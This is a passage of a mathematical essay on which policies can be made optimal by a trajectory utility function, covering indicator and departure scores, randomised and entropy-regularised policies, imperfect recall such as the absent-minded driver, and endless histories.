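To calculate the departure score, we need to know what π prescribes even at histories it never reaches. In the example, π switches off at step 1, so a machine that follows π never gets to step 2, but the score of "wait, wait, wait" still depends on what π prescribes at steps 2 and 3. The commenter on Shah's essay connected the flaw to this issue, and had asked roughly ten days earlier whether a policy needs to specify actions for impossible histories.

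The answer is no for the indicator, which only requires instructions for histories where the agent has followed π so far. A second policy, ρ, switches off at step 1 and, if the machine is still running, switches off at the next opportunity. π and ρ behave identically and have the same indicator, which is 1 for "off" and 0 for everything else, but their departure scores differ. "Wait, off" gets −2 under π's departure score and −1 under ρ's, while "wait, wait, wait" gets −1 under π's and −3 under ρ's. After a missed shutdown, running on therefore scores higher under π's departure score, and shutting down scores higher under ρ's.

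Our definition of a policy supplies these instructions. Game theorists likewise define a strategy to include moves for positions that the player's own earlier moves rule out. If a rule covers only the histories it can reach, we can fill in the rest however we like. Whatever we choose, the rule is uniquely optimal from the start under the resulting departure score, but our choice determines which behaviour scores highest after a mistake.

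Mistakes could happen if, contrary to our definitions, the recorded action sometimes differed from the one the policy chose. Suppose π prescribes pressing button 0 or button 1 for 200 steps, and 1% of presses register as the wrong button. The machine also has an off button that never fails. Following π leads to two departures on average, while switching off immediately counts as only one, so switching off is better under the departure score. Following π is still better under the indicator, because it has about a 13% chance of producing a perfect record and switching off has none. But after the first faulty press, all the remaining options score the same under the indicator.

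## Can a policy that randomises be made optimal?

So far π has been deterministic, so only one action at each history counted as following it. Suppose instead that, in the one-toss example, π presses button 0 with probability 0.7 and button 1 with probability 0.3 after heads, and always presses button 1 after tails. Pressing either button after heads then follows π, but pressing button 0 after tails still departs from it.

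The *support* of π at a history is the set of actions that π takes with positive probability there. We extend the indicator utility by letting U be 1 if every action in the trajectory is in the support of π at the history where it is taken, and 0 otherwise. In the example, U is 1 on H0, H1 and T1, and 0 on T0.

The earlier proof still works. A trajectory that includes an action outside the support of π has probability 0 under π, so V(π) = 1, which is the maximum. This holds in every environment with the same U. If π is deterministic, U is the earlier indicator.

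The same reasoning applies to every policy that stays within the support of π, whatever probabilities it uses. In the example, policies 01 and 11 have value 1, and so does a policy that presses either button with equal probability after heads and presses 1 after tails. Policies 00 and 10 press 0 after tails, so they have value ½.

An appendix to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves a version of this result for rewards given at each step. It covers policies that choose an action using only the current state, in environments with finitely many states and actions. For any such policy in any such environment, some reward function makes the policy optimal (Proposition 3). The reward works like the departure score. It is 0 if the action is in the policy's support at the current state and −1 otherwise, so the policy always gets the maximum total of 0. The reward depends only on the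 current state and action, so calculating it doesn't require a record of the history.

The paper adds that any policy that avoids the actions π never takes is also optimal, and that a deterministic π is therefore the only optimal policy. As with the indicator, an optimal policy can still differ from a deterministic π at states that π never visits.

If π gives every action positive probability, however small, every trajectory is in the support, so U is constant and every policy is optimal. A policy that follows 01 but presses the wrong button once in a million tosses behaves almost exactly like 01, but its support indicator is 1 on all four trajectories. Its value under the indicator of 01 is 0.999999, just short of optimal.

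### Why utilities cannot record the probabilities

If a policy randomises between two or more actions at a reachable history, no utility function over trajectories makes it uniquely optimal.

To prove this, take a reachable history h at which π mixes, and keep the rest of π fixed. Let Q(a) be the expected utility if the agent takes action a at h and follows π afterwards. Then

V(π) = K + P(h) × Σ π(a | h) Q(a),

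where P(h) is the probability of reaching h and K is the contribution of all trajectories that don't pass through h. An agent that remembers its whole history can be at h only once per trajectory, so K, P(h) and Q(a) don't depend on the probabilities at h. The value of the policy is therefore linear in those probabilities.

With a 0.7/0.3 mix, the sum is 0.7 × Q(0) + 0.3 × Q(1). If Q(0) is larger than Q(1), the agent should always press 0, which would raise its value by P(h) × 0.3 × (Q(0) − Q(1)). If Q(1) is larger, it should always press 1. So π can be optimal only if Q(0) = Q(1), in which case any other mix, or either button alone, is just as good.

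For example, let U(H0) = 3 and U(H1) = 1. The mix averages 2.4 after heads, while always pressing 0 gets 3. If we raise U(H1) to 3, the mix also gets 3, but so does everything else the agent could do after heads. Someone who knew U, and knew that π was optimal for it, could not work out the probability of 0.7.

The argument works for any number of actions, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. If we apply it at one history after another, we can replace any randomising policy with a deterministic one that is at least as good. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives the standard version for a single objective, which is that at least one optimal policy is deterministic when there are finitely many states and actions.

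The proof depends on a policy's value being an average of trajectory utilities. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including functions from trajectories to real numbers, and give an aim that such functions can't express. The aim is for a given trajectory to happen with at least a certain probability, with no preference for a higher one. If a utility function favours that trajectory, making it more likely always increases expected utility. To express the aim, we need to calculate an expected value and then check whether it reaches the threshold.

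Rodriguez-Soto describes the same difference in the order of operations for agents with several objectives. We can apply a utility function to the result of each run and then average, which suits a patient who will have a treatment only once. We can also average the results first and then apply the utility function, which suits a commuter who cares about average travel time over many months.

A 0.7/0.3 mix can be the only optimal policy if we average the outcomes before applying the utility function. Suppose that on each run an agent gives one meal to one of two shelters, and the utility of giving x meals to the first and y to the second is x^0.7 × y^0.3. One shelter always gets nothing, so every run has utility 0 and every policy has expected utility 0. But if the agent picks the first shelter with probability p, the shelters get p and 1 − p meals per run on average. The utility of these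 averages is p^0.7 × (1 − p)^0.3, which is highest only at p = 0.7. This objective is not expected utility, however.

### Putting the random seed in the history

Computer programs usually randomise by calculating their choices from a starting number called a seed. If the history includes the seed, the program's policy is deterministic.

Suppose the agent sees a random digit from 0 to 9 along with the coin. After heads, it presses button 0 if the digit is from 0 to 6, and button 1 otherwise. After tails, it always presses button 1. Someone who can't see the digits would see the same 0.7/0.3 behaviour as before. But the coin and the digit together determine the button, so the ordinary indicator utility makes this policy uniquely optimal.

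The indicator rewards the agent for pressing the button that goes with the digit, so pressing the buttons in the right proportions isn't enough. When the coin lands heads, the original policy always succeeds. An agent that always presses 0 matches it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores the digit and makes its own 0.7/0.3 random choice matches it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An agent that presses 0 on digits 3 to 9 and 1 on digits 0 to 2 also has the right proportions, but it agrees with the original policy only on digits 3 to 6, or 40% of the time.

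The 0.7 now comes from the environment, which makes all ten digits equally likely. If the digits 7, 8 and 9 together came up half the time, the policy would still be uniquely optimal for U, but it would press each button half the time after heads.

### Adding a bonus for randomness

We can also keep the seed out of the history and change what the agent maximises. The *entropy* of a policy's choice measures how random it is. If the agent takes action a with probability q(a), the entropy is

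H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a),

with natural logarithms. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and log 2, or about 0.693, for an even choice between two actions. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds λ times the entropy to the reward at each step, where λ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain that the bonus encourages exploration and makes the best policy change smoothly when the rewards change.

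They also prove that any policy that gives every action positive probability is optimal for some reward under this objective. The simplest such reward is λ log π(a | s), where s is the current state. For a single choice with λ = 1, a policy q scores

Σ q(a) log π(a) − Σ q(a) log q(a) = −Σ q(a) log (q(a)/π(a)).

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from π, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when q = π and positive otherwise, so π scores 0 and every other policy scores less. For the 0.7/0.3 policy:

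| Agent's behaviour | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the first action | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| 0.7/0.3 mix | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| even mix | −0.780 | 0.693 | −0.087 |
| always the second action | −1.204 | 0 | −1.204 |

Without the bonus, always taking the first action would be best, as the linearity argument says.

For a longer interaction, let U be the sum of log π(a | h) over the steps of a trajectory. With the bonus, a policy's total score is minus the divergence between the probabilities it gives to trajectories and those π gives to them. The environment contributes the same factors to both, so they cancel. Therefore π scores 0 in every environment, and any policy that acts differently at a reachable history scores less.

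The rewards now depend on the 0.7 probability. For a single choice, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/λ), where r(a) is the reward. With λ = 1, the first action's reward must exceed the second's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. With λ = 2, the difference must be about 1.69, so an observer needs to know λ to calculate the probabilities from the rewards.

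A policy still doesn't determine a single reward function. In an endless interaction with discount factor γ, Cao and colleagues show that we can pick any function v of the state, and the policy is optimal for the reward

λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected v of the next state).

The function v is the score the agent can expect from each state, and the extra terms move reward between the present and the future without changing which action is best. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n numbers are free. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for more general state spaces and confirm that no other rewards are compatible.

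The bonus also reverses which policies can be uniquely optimal. With finite rewards, the best policy under the entropy bonus gives every action positive probability, so a deterministic policy is never optimal. The logarithmic reward can't make one optimal either, because it would have to include log 0, which isn't finite. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to other bonuses of a similar form and finds that deterministic policies can't be optimal under those either. A constant utility function makes every policy optimal under ordinary expected utility, but only the uniformly random policy is optimal once we add the entropy bonus.

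This is a different sense of "optimal", because the bonus depends on the probabilities with which the agent chose, and a trajectory records only what it did. Two agents could press the same buttons after the same tosses and get different bonuses if one chose at random and the other followed a fixed rule. The theorem about entropy-regularised agents is true, but it doesn't show that a randomising policy uniquely maximises the expected value of any trajectory utility function.

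### Reading a language model's probabilities as rewards

A language model is a policy whose history is the text so far and whose action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model calculates a score called a logit for each token and converts the logits into probabilities, all of which are positive. Its support indicator is therefore constant and gives no information about how the model behaves. The logarithmic reward is more informative because, summed over a whole text, it is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write that text.

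Several recent papers interpret language models in this way. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) proves that any language model can be seen as optimal for some reward with an entropy bonus. Its logits then serve as Q(a), which includes future bonuses. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, is equivalent to a method for inferring rewards from an expert's behaviour. It then uses the fine-tuned model to calculate a reward for every token for use in further training.

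Such a reward exists whether or not the model writes well, because the result in *Direct Value Optimization* applies to any logits, including those of a network with random weights that produces gibberish. To get a useful reward, we need an assumption about the training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work that finds a general-purpose "endogenous reward" inside any model trained to predict the next token. The derivation assumes that the training text comes from experts who write almost optimally. For a model trained on bad text, the same calculation produces a reward for writing bad text.

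*LC-ERD* (2026) derives a unique reward from a model's logits, but it is unique only as the smallest reward that fits. The paper states that rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by terms like v(s) above. Belomestny and colleagues use least squares to select one of the compatible rewards, and say that this doesn't remove the ambiguity.

Whether a randomising policy is optimal also depends on the form of the bonus. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses a model's log-probabilities as the reward, but replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from that model. For a single choice, the best policy is then proportional to the original probabilities raised to the power 1 + α, where α is the weight on the reward. With α = 1, a 0.7/0.3 mix becomes roughly 0.84/0.16. The original model isn't optimal for its own log-probabilities here, because the reward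 is higher for likely tokens and the penalty doesn't offset this.

### An agent that cannot tell where it is

The linearity argument assumed that the agent can reach a given history only once. This is true if the agent remembers everything, but an agent with limited memory may be unable to tell a later situation from an earlier one.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example, the absent-minded driver. A driver gets home by taking the second exit from a highway, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If the driver takes neither, they spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

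A deterministic driver can't get home. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. If the driver continues with probability x each time, they get home with probability x(1 − x) and reach the motel with probability x², so the expected utility is

4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives an expected value of 1.25. The maximum is 4/3, reached only at x = 2/3. The same probability applies twice on one trajectory, which produces the x² term and gives the value curve a single peak.

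We can choose the payoffs to make any probability p between 0 and 1 the unique best choice. Let the first exit be worth 0, the second 2p, and the motel 2p − 1. An agent that continues with probability x at each exit then has expected utility 2px − x², which equals p² − (x − p)² and is highest only at x = p. For p = 2/3 the payoffs are 0, 4/3 and 1/3, which are Piccione and Rubinstein's divided by three. For p = 0.7 they are 0, 1.4 and 0.4, so a trajectory utility function can make 0.7 the unique optimum for an agent with this kind of memory.

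This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because we have ruled out most of the competing policies. A driver who could count exits would continue once, exit at the second, and get 4 for certain. The utility function also has to assign different values to the two exits, which the driver cannot tell apart. The same utility function no longer works in every environment. If roadworks closed the first exit, the driver would only face a decision at the second and should always exit.

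An agent can randomise at each decision, or it can choose a complete deterministic plan at random before it starts. Kuhn's theorem (1953) shows that the two methods can produce the same probabilities of outcomes if the agent has *perfect recall*, meaning that it remembers everything it has observed and done. For example, our 0.7/0.3 policy for the coin is equivalent to choosing policy 01 with probability 0.7 and policy 11 with probability 0.3 before the toss. Its value is 0.7 × V(01) + 0.3 × V(11), which can't be more than the larger of V(01) and V(11). The same argument gives a second proof that randomising never gives a strict advantage to an agent with perfect recall.

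The absent-minded driver can't replace randomising at each exit with choosing a plan at random at the outset. Whichever plan they choose, they follow the same instruction at both exits, so they never continue at the first and exit at the second. Their expected payoff from choosing a plan at random therefore can't exceed 1.

Ordinary forgetting doesn't give an agent a reason to randomise. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, forgets which, and presses again, and the utility is 1 if the two presses match. If it picks at random between the plans "0 both times" and "1 both times", the presses always match. If it randomises evenly at each press, they match only half the time, so the two methods are not equivalent. But the presses also always match if the agent simply plans to press 0 both times, so it gains nothing by randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell (1957),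 that randomising can be strictly better only if the agent may meet the same situation twice in one run without being able to tell.

Conversely, they prove that whenever this can happen, some payoffs make randomising strictly better. An example is the single-trajectory indicator, with a payoff of 1 for one outcome that requires different actions on two indistinguishable occasions and 0 for all others. If only getting home counts, the driver's value is x(1 − x), and the unique best policy is an even mix, which gets the driver home a quarter of the time.

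A further puzzle is whether the driver should stick to the plan. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 will be at the first exit 60% of the times they have to decide. Piccione and Rubinstein show that if a driver who believes this recalculates the best rule from that point on, they will choose to continue with probability 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that there is no inconsistency.

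The conflict goes away if the driver considers changing only the present choice and assumes that they follow the 2/3 rule at the other exit. Continuing from the first exit is then worth 2 on average, so continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the rule. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) builds its algorithms around this kind of test, which a policy passes if changing any single choice would not improve the result. Our definition of "optimal" compares whole policies from the start, so it selects 2/3 whichever account of the driver's reasoning is right.

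Software can be in the driver's position too. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation system that runs on many phones and can't communicate between them during the day. If every phone follows the same deterministic rule, all the users see the same content and the system learns little about what people like. Suppose there are two phones and two songs, and the system wants to try both songs. If each phone plays the first song with probability x, both songs get played with probability 2x(1 − x), which is highest when x = 1/2. Another example in the paper is an agent that acts both in the real world and in simulations that test it, and can't remember in one what happened in the other.

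### Continuous actions

A robot arm may be able to apply any force within a range. If the policy draws the force from a continuous distribution, each force has probability 0. The support as we defined it is then empty, so every trajectory contains an action outside it and the indicator is 0 everywhere.

We can repair the construction by choosing, for each history, a set of actions to which π gives total probability 1, and letting U be 1 if every action falls in the set for its history. Over finitely many steps, all the agent's actions fall in their sets with probability 1, so V(π) = 1 as before. If the policy draws a force uniformly between 0 and 1, the natural set is the interval from 0 to 1.

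But the choice of set is partly arbitrary. We could remove the point 0.5 from the interval, and π would still have value 1 because it picks exactly 0.5 with probability 0. Removing the point would lower the value of a policy that always applies a force of 0.5 from 1 to 0. We can exclude any particular force this way, but some deterministic policy will always have value 1 too, because a set with probability 1 can't be empty.

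A Gaussian policy draws its action from a bell curve, so it gives positive probability to every interval. Its support in the usual sense is therefore the whole number line, and the indicator is constant, as it is for a language model. The linearity argument still applies, with an integral in place of the sum, so no other trajectory utility function makes the Gaussian policy uniquely optimal either.

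With an entropy bonus, we can use the logarithm of the policy's probability density as the reward when actions are continuous. Cao and colleagues say that their results largely carry over to continuous settings, although the proofs need some technical care. For a Gaussian policy with mean m and standard deviation σ, the reward for action a is −(a − m)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. This reward is highest at m, so without the bonus the agent should always choose m. With a bonus of weight 1, the Gaussian policy is uniquely optimal, and always choosing m scores minus infinity because the continuous version of entropy is minus infinity for a policy that never varies.

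## What happens when the history never ends?

Until now, every interaction has stopped after finitely many rounds, so we could list the trajectories and add up their utilities. Now suppose the agent sees a coin toss and presses a button at every step, forever. A trajectory is then an infinite sequence o₁a₁o₂a₂…, and there are too many of these to number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

We can still calculate the probability of any finite history by multiplying the probabilities along it. Wyeth and Hutter use a standard theorem of measure theory to show that exactly one probability distribution over complete trajectories agrees with these finite-history probabilities, even if some trajectories stop early. The value V(π) is the average of U under this distribution, and this average is now an integral instead of a finite sum.

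### Why the indicator still works

Let U again be the indicator of C(π), the set of trajectories that follow π throughout. An agent that follows π has probability 0 of departing from it at any given step. The probability that at least one event in a numbered list happens is at most the sum of the events' probabilities, even if the list is infinite. The probability of ever departing is therefore at most a sum of zeros, which is 0. So V(π) = 1, and no policy can do better.

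The same argument works for a stochastic policy and its support indicator. There are only finitely many histories of each length, and at each one π takes an action outside its support with probability 0, so the agent stays within the support for ever with probability 1. The repair for continuous actions also carries over. It gives each history a set of actions from which π chooses with probability 1, so the agent leaves the set at any given step with probability 0. Because there are only countably many steps, the probability that it ever does so is also 0.

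A deterministic policy π is still uniquely optimal when the history never ends. The earlier proof works unchanged because it only concerns the first history where another policy differs from π, and that history is always finite.

What changes is how rivals with small error rates score. With 20 tosses, a rival that presses the wrong button once in a million presses has a value of about 0.99998. In an endless interaction its value is 0, because 0.999999ⁿ tends to 0 as n grows. It scores no better than a policy that is always wrong. A rival can keep a positive value only if its errors become rare quickly enough. If it errs at step n with probability 1/(n + 1)², its chance of never erring is

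¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = ½.

If the probability of an error at step n is 1/(n + 1) instead, the chance of getting through the first n steps without an error is also 1/(n + 1). This chance approaches 0 as n grows, so the value is 0.

Endless histories also allow utility functions that depend on long-run frequencies. Suppose there is nothing to observe, and π presses button 0 with probability 0.7 and button 1 with probability 0.3 at every step. Its support indicator is constant. Let U be 1 if the fraction of 0s tends to 0.7, and 0 otherwise. By the law of large numbers, π has value 1, while a policy that presses each button half the time has value 0. U depends on the 0.7, but it doesn't make π uniquely optimal. A deterministic policy that repeats seven 0s and three 1s also has value 1, as does one that presses only button 1 for the first million steps and then follows π.

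### When every trajectory has probability zero

The version that gives 1 to a single trajectory τ* can fail to distinguish between any policies. If the environment tosses a fair coin at every step, the first n tosses match those in τ* with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability of τ* is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so it is 0 whatever the agent does. Every policy then has value 0, and π is optimal only in the sense that every policy is optimal for a constant utility function.

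This affects the popular form of the argument, which ranks the agent's actual history above every other. Whatever sequence of tosses the agent sees had probability 0 in advance, so a bonus for it doesn't raise the expected utility of any policy.

The failure requires the coin as well as an endless history. In a deterministic environment, π still produces τ* with certainty. The version also works if the coin becomes predictable fast enough. If toss n lands heads with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1)², the tosses are all heads with probability ½, by the same product as above. Suppose the utility function assigns 1 to the trajectory that π produces when every toss is heads, and 0 to all others. Then π has a value of ½, and any policy that acts differently along that trajectory has a lower value.

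In the finite case, a second proof that π is optimal for the indicator of C(π) added up the indicators of its trajectories one by one. That proof fails when the history never ends. If a fair coin is flipped at every step, each trajectory contributes 0, yet π has value 1. We can only add probabilities over countably many trajectories, and here C(π) contains uncountably many. The proof above avoids this problem by adding over steps.

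In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) face the same difficulty when deriving an agent's utility function from its preferences. They use the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which in its original form requires a countable set of outcomes. They therefore take only finite trajectories as outcomes, and mention an extra axiom that would allow infinite ones. The indicator construction doesn't need this axiom because it defines a utility function directly instead of deriving one from preferences.

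### Adding up rewards for ever

Over an endless history, π's match score is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A policy that deviates from π once and then matches it forever also has an infinite score, and so does one that matches π only at every thousandth step.

Averaging doesn't separate π from every other policy either. After n steps, a policy that has departed from π once has an average of (n − 1)/n per step, which tends to π's average of 1. Even a policy that departs infinitely many times, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, has a long-run average of 1. A policy that departs at every tenth step averages 0.9, so the long-run average falls below 1 only if departures keep happening often enough.

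There are three ways to restore the ranking:

- **Discounting.** With a discount factor γ, π's match score is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A departure at step n costs γⁿ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, π scores 10, and a single departure costs 1 at step 1 but only about 0.006 at step 50.
- **Penalties only.** Under the departure score, π gets 0, and any policy that might depart has a negative expected score.
- **Comparing running totals.** Under the *overtaking criterion*, one policy beats another if its expected total so far is higher from some step onwards. π's lead over a rival is the expected number of times the rival has departed so far. This number never falls, and it is positive once the rival has had a chance to depart.

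Under the departure score, a rival policy that departs at every step and one that departs at every thousandth step both score minus infinity. A rival can even have an expected score of minus infinity although it always departs only finitely many times. For example, it could toss a fair coin until the first heads and then depart 2ᵏ times if this took k tosses. It would then score −2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ, so each possible k contributes −1 to the expected score. If we want all utilities and expected utilities to be finite, we have to discount or use the indicator.

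The overtaking criterion compares policies in pairs without giving each trajectory a number, so it isn't expected utility in our sense. It also leaves some pairs of rival policies unranked. If one departs from the given policy at steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and another at steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 and so on, each repeatedly passes the other in total reward and neither stays ahead.

Shah replied to the commenter that both the match score and the commenter's repair (1 per step until the first departure) work if the interaction never ends. We can assess this claim using the table, which shows whether π beats every policy that acts differently at some reachable history.

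| How we combine the steps | 1 per match | 1 per step until the first departure | −1 per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | no | no | yes |
| Long-run average | no | yes | no |
| Discounted total | yes | yes | yes |
| Running totals | yes | yes | yes |

Under plain totals, the repair gives a finite score to a rival that is certain to depart from π. But a rival that departs only if the first toss is heads gets an infinite total half the time, so its expected total is infinite, like π's. Under long-run averages, the repair works because a trajectory that never departs averages 1 and any other trajectory averages 0, which are the values the indicator gives.

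Shah's reply is therefore correct with discounting or running totals, but not with plain totals. Discounting is standard in reinforcement learning, so the problem is more an unstated assumption than an error in the argument. Because no history ends early, any discount factor between 0 and 1 makes π uniquely optimal under the match score.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a variant that gives +1 for the action a desired policy prescribes and −1 for any other. They consider policies that depend only on the current state, and define the utility of an infinite trajectory as the limit of its running totals. They point out that this limit may not exist. For example, an agent that alternates between matching and departing has running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Giving the trajectory a constant chance of ending at each step solves this, and is how they suggest representing a discount factor. But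 their model also lets the chance of ending depend on the action, and when it does, the variant has the same flaw as the match score.

### Keeping expected utility defined

A score with no upper or lower limit can cause a worse problem than a tie. Suppose a game pays 2ᵏ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss k. Each k contributes 2ᵏ × 1/2ᵏ = 1 to the expected payment, so the total is infinite. If the game instead pays 2ᵏ when k is even and takes 2ᵏ away when k is odd, the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. Their difference is undefined, so the game has no expected utility.

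The problem gets worse if the agent is uncertain about its environment. De Blanc's proof considers an agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability. If utility has no upper limit, there are infinitely many environments in which the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1. This is because utility can grow faster than any computable function along a sequence of environments, while de Blanc's assumptions keep the probabilities from shrinking that fast. The sum of these products over all environments therefore can't converge to a finite value.

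A bounded utility function avoids these problems, because the average of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1, however many environments or trajectories there are. The indicator is bounded and depends only on countably many conditions, one for each step, so every policy has a well-defined value even under de Blanc's assumptions about the agent's beliefs. If the agent is uncertain about its environment, we can treat the possible environments as one combined environment, and the indicator of π makes π optimal there too.

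### A departure can come arbitrarily late

Under the indicator, no finite amount of agreement guarantees that two trajectories have similar utilities. Suppose two trajectories both follow π for a million steps, after which one follows π for ever and the other departs from it at the next step. The first has utility 1 and the second has utility 0, and the same would be true if we replaced a million with any other number.

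A utility function without such jumps is *continuous*. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) define continuity in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* as follows: for every positive ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have utilities within ε of each other. The indicator fails this condition for every ε below 1 if the agent always has at least two actions.

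Under a discounted sum of bounded rewards, two trajectories that agree for long enough have almost the same score. For example, if the rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.0003 to the total. The indicator can differ by 1 between two trajectories no matter how long they agree, so it is not a discounted sum of bounded rewards for any discount factor below 1.

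Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* shows that if the number of steps is fixed, we can convert a utility function into rewards, or rewards into a utility function, without changing which policies are best. On endless histories, every discounted sum of bounded rewards is equivalent to a bounded utility function, but some bounded utility functions are not equivalent to any such sum. Armstrong's counterexample is the indicator of a policy that always takes the same one of two actions, which gives a utility of 1 if the agent only ever takes that action and 0 if it ever takes the other.

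Armstrong's conversion method uses a reference policy and the utility the agent could expect if it switched to that policy now. The reward at each step is the change in this expected utility, scaled up to cancel the discount. In the counterexample, the reference policy always takes the wrong action, so the expected utility is 0 at every history. Every reward is therefore 0, and the policy that would have earned a utility of 1 gets no more reward than any other.

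But the method works on the same example if we use π as the reference policy. As long as the agent follows π, the expectation stays at 1 and the rewards are 0. At the first departure, the expectation drops to 0 and the reward is −1 divided by the weight of that step. The discounted total is 0 if the agent never departs and −1 if it does, which is the indicator minus 1. The penalties have to grow without limit as the first departure gets later. With γ = 0.9, a first departure at step 100 needs a penalty of about 34,000. The counterexample therefore rules out only bounded rewards.

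The jump also means that no program can compute the indicator by reading a trajectory step by step. A program given π can output 0 as soon as the trajectory departs from π, but it can never confirm a 1. Yang and colleagues cite the general result that every computable objective of this kind is continuous.

Discontinuous objectives can also be impossible to learn. Yang and colleagues prove that if an objective is continuous, some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples that doesn't depend on the environment's unknown probabilities. They do this by cutting the objective off after enough steps and solving the resulting finite problem. In an earlier paper, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), they studied objectives in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always avoid the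 fire". They proved that an algorithm with the same guarantee exists for every such objective with a finite horizon but for none with an infinite horizon.

Suppose one of two buttons never starts a fire, and the other starts one with some tiny probability at each press. Over an endless history, always pressing the first button avoids fire with probability 1, and always pressing the second avoids it with probability 0. But for any fixed number of trial presses, the risk could be so small that the agent would probably see no fire in those presses.

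The indicator of π doesn't have this difficulty if the learner knows π. The learner can output π without taking any samples, and π has value 1 in every environment. This agrees with the 2023 paper, which shows that continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learning.

### A continuous substitute

If we want a continuous utility function that makes π optimal, we can let late departures count for less. Let N be the number of steps for which the agent follows π before its first departure, and let

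U = 1 − γᴺ,

with U = 1 if the agent never departs. With γ = 0.9, a trajectory that departs at the first step has utility 0. One that departs after 10 matching steps has utility 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and one that departs after 50 has about 0.995.

This function is continuous, because the utilities of two trajectories that agree for H steps differ by at most γᴴ. If the trajectories departed within those steps, they have the same N and the same utility. If neither did, both utilities are between 1 − γᴴ and 1. The function is also a discounted sum of bounded rewards, because U is (1 − γ) times the discounted total in the commenter's repair, which is 1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹.

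π gets a utility of 1 with certainty, and any policy that might depart has an expected utility below 1. So π is uniquely optimal, in every environment and for every γ between 0 and 1. For a stochastic policy, we can let N count the steps before the first action outside its support, and π is then optimal but not uniquely so, as with the support indicator.

The drawback is that the substitute barely penalizes late departures. With γ = 0.9, a rival policy that follows π for 100 steps and then departs has a utility of about 0.99997, and one that errs with probability 0.001 at each step has an expected utility of about 0.99. Both values are 0 under the indicator. As γ approaches 1, the utility of any trajectory that ever departs from π falls towards 0, so the indicator is the limit of the substitutes.

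Researchers who train agents on temporal-logic objectives often use a similar approximation. Yang and colleagues describe methods that replace the original objective with a discounted one, whose best policy is optimal for the original only in a limit that the settings never reach. Here π is the best policy at every setting, because the substitute changes the size of the penalties but not which trajectories earn the maximum.

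### Utility functions with no optimal policy

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a utility function that no policy maximises. An agent may press a button once. Pressing it at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing at step 10 is therefore worth 0.9, and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99. Whatever step the agent chooses, pressing one step later would be better. Randomising doesn't help, because the agent could delay every possible press by one step and improve its average utility.

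An agent that decides one step at a time can always get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting, while pressing now would give it strictly less. If it always keeps the best possibilities open, it waits for ever and gets 0, the worst possible result. It can avoid this by settling for a nearly optimal policy. For example, pressing at step 1,000 comes within 0.001 of anything it could achieve.

This doesn't affect the construction, because there we choose the utility function after the policy. "Press at step 7" and "never press" are each optimal for their own indicator. But the example shows that the converse, that every utility function has an optimal policy, can fail when the interaction never ends.

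Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous and the sets of actions and observations are finite. They take a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. Because there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies choose the same action at the first history. Among those, infinitely many choose the same action at the second history, and so on. These shared actions define a limiting policy, and continuity ensures that its value is the limit of the values in the sequence.

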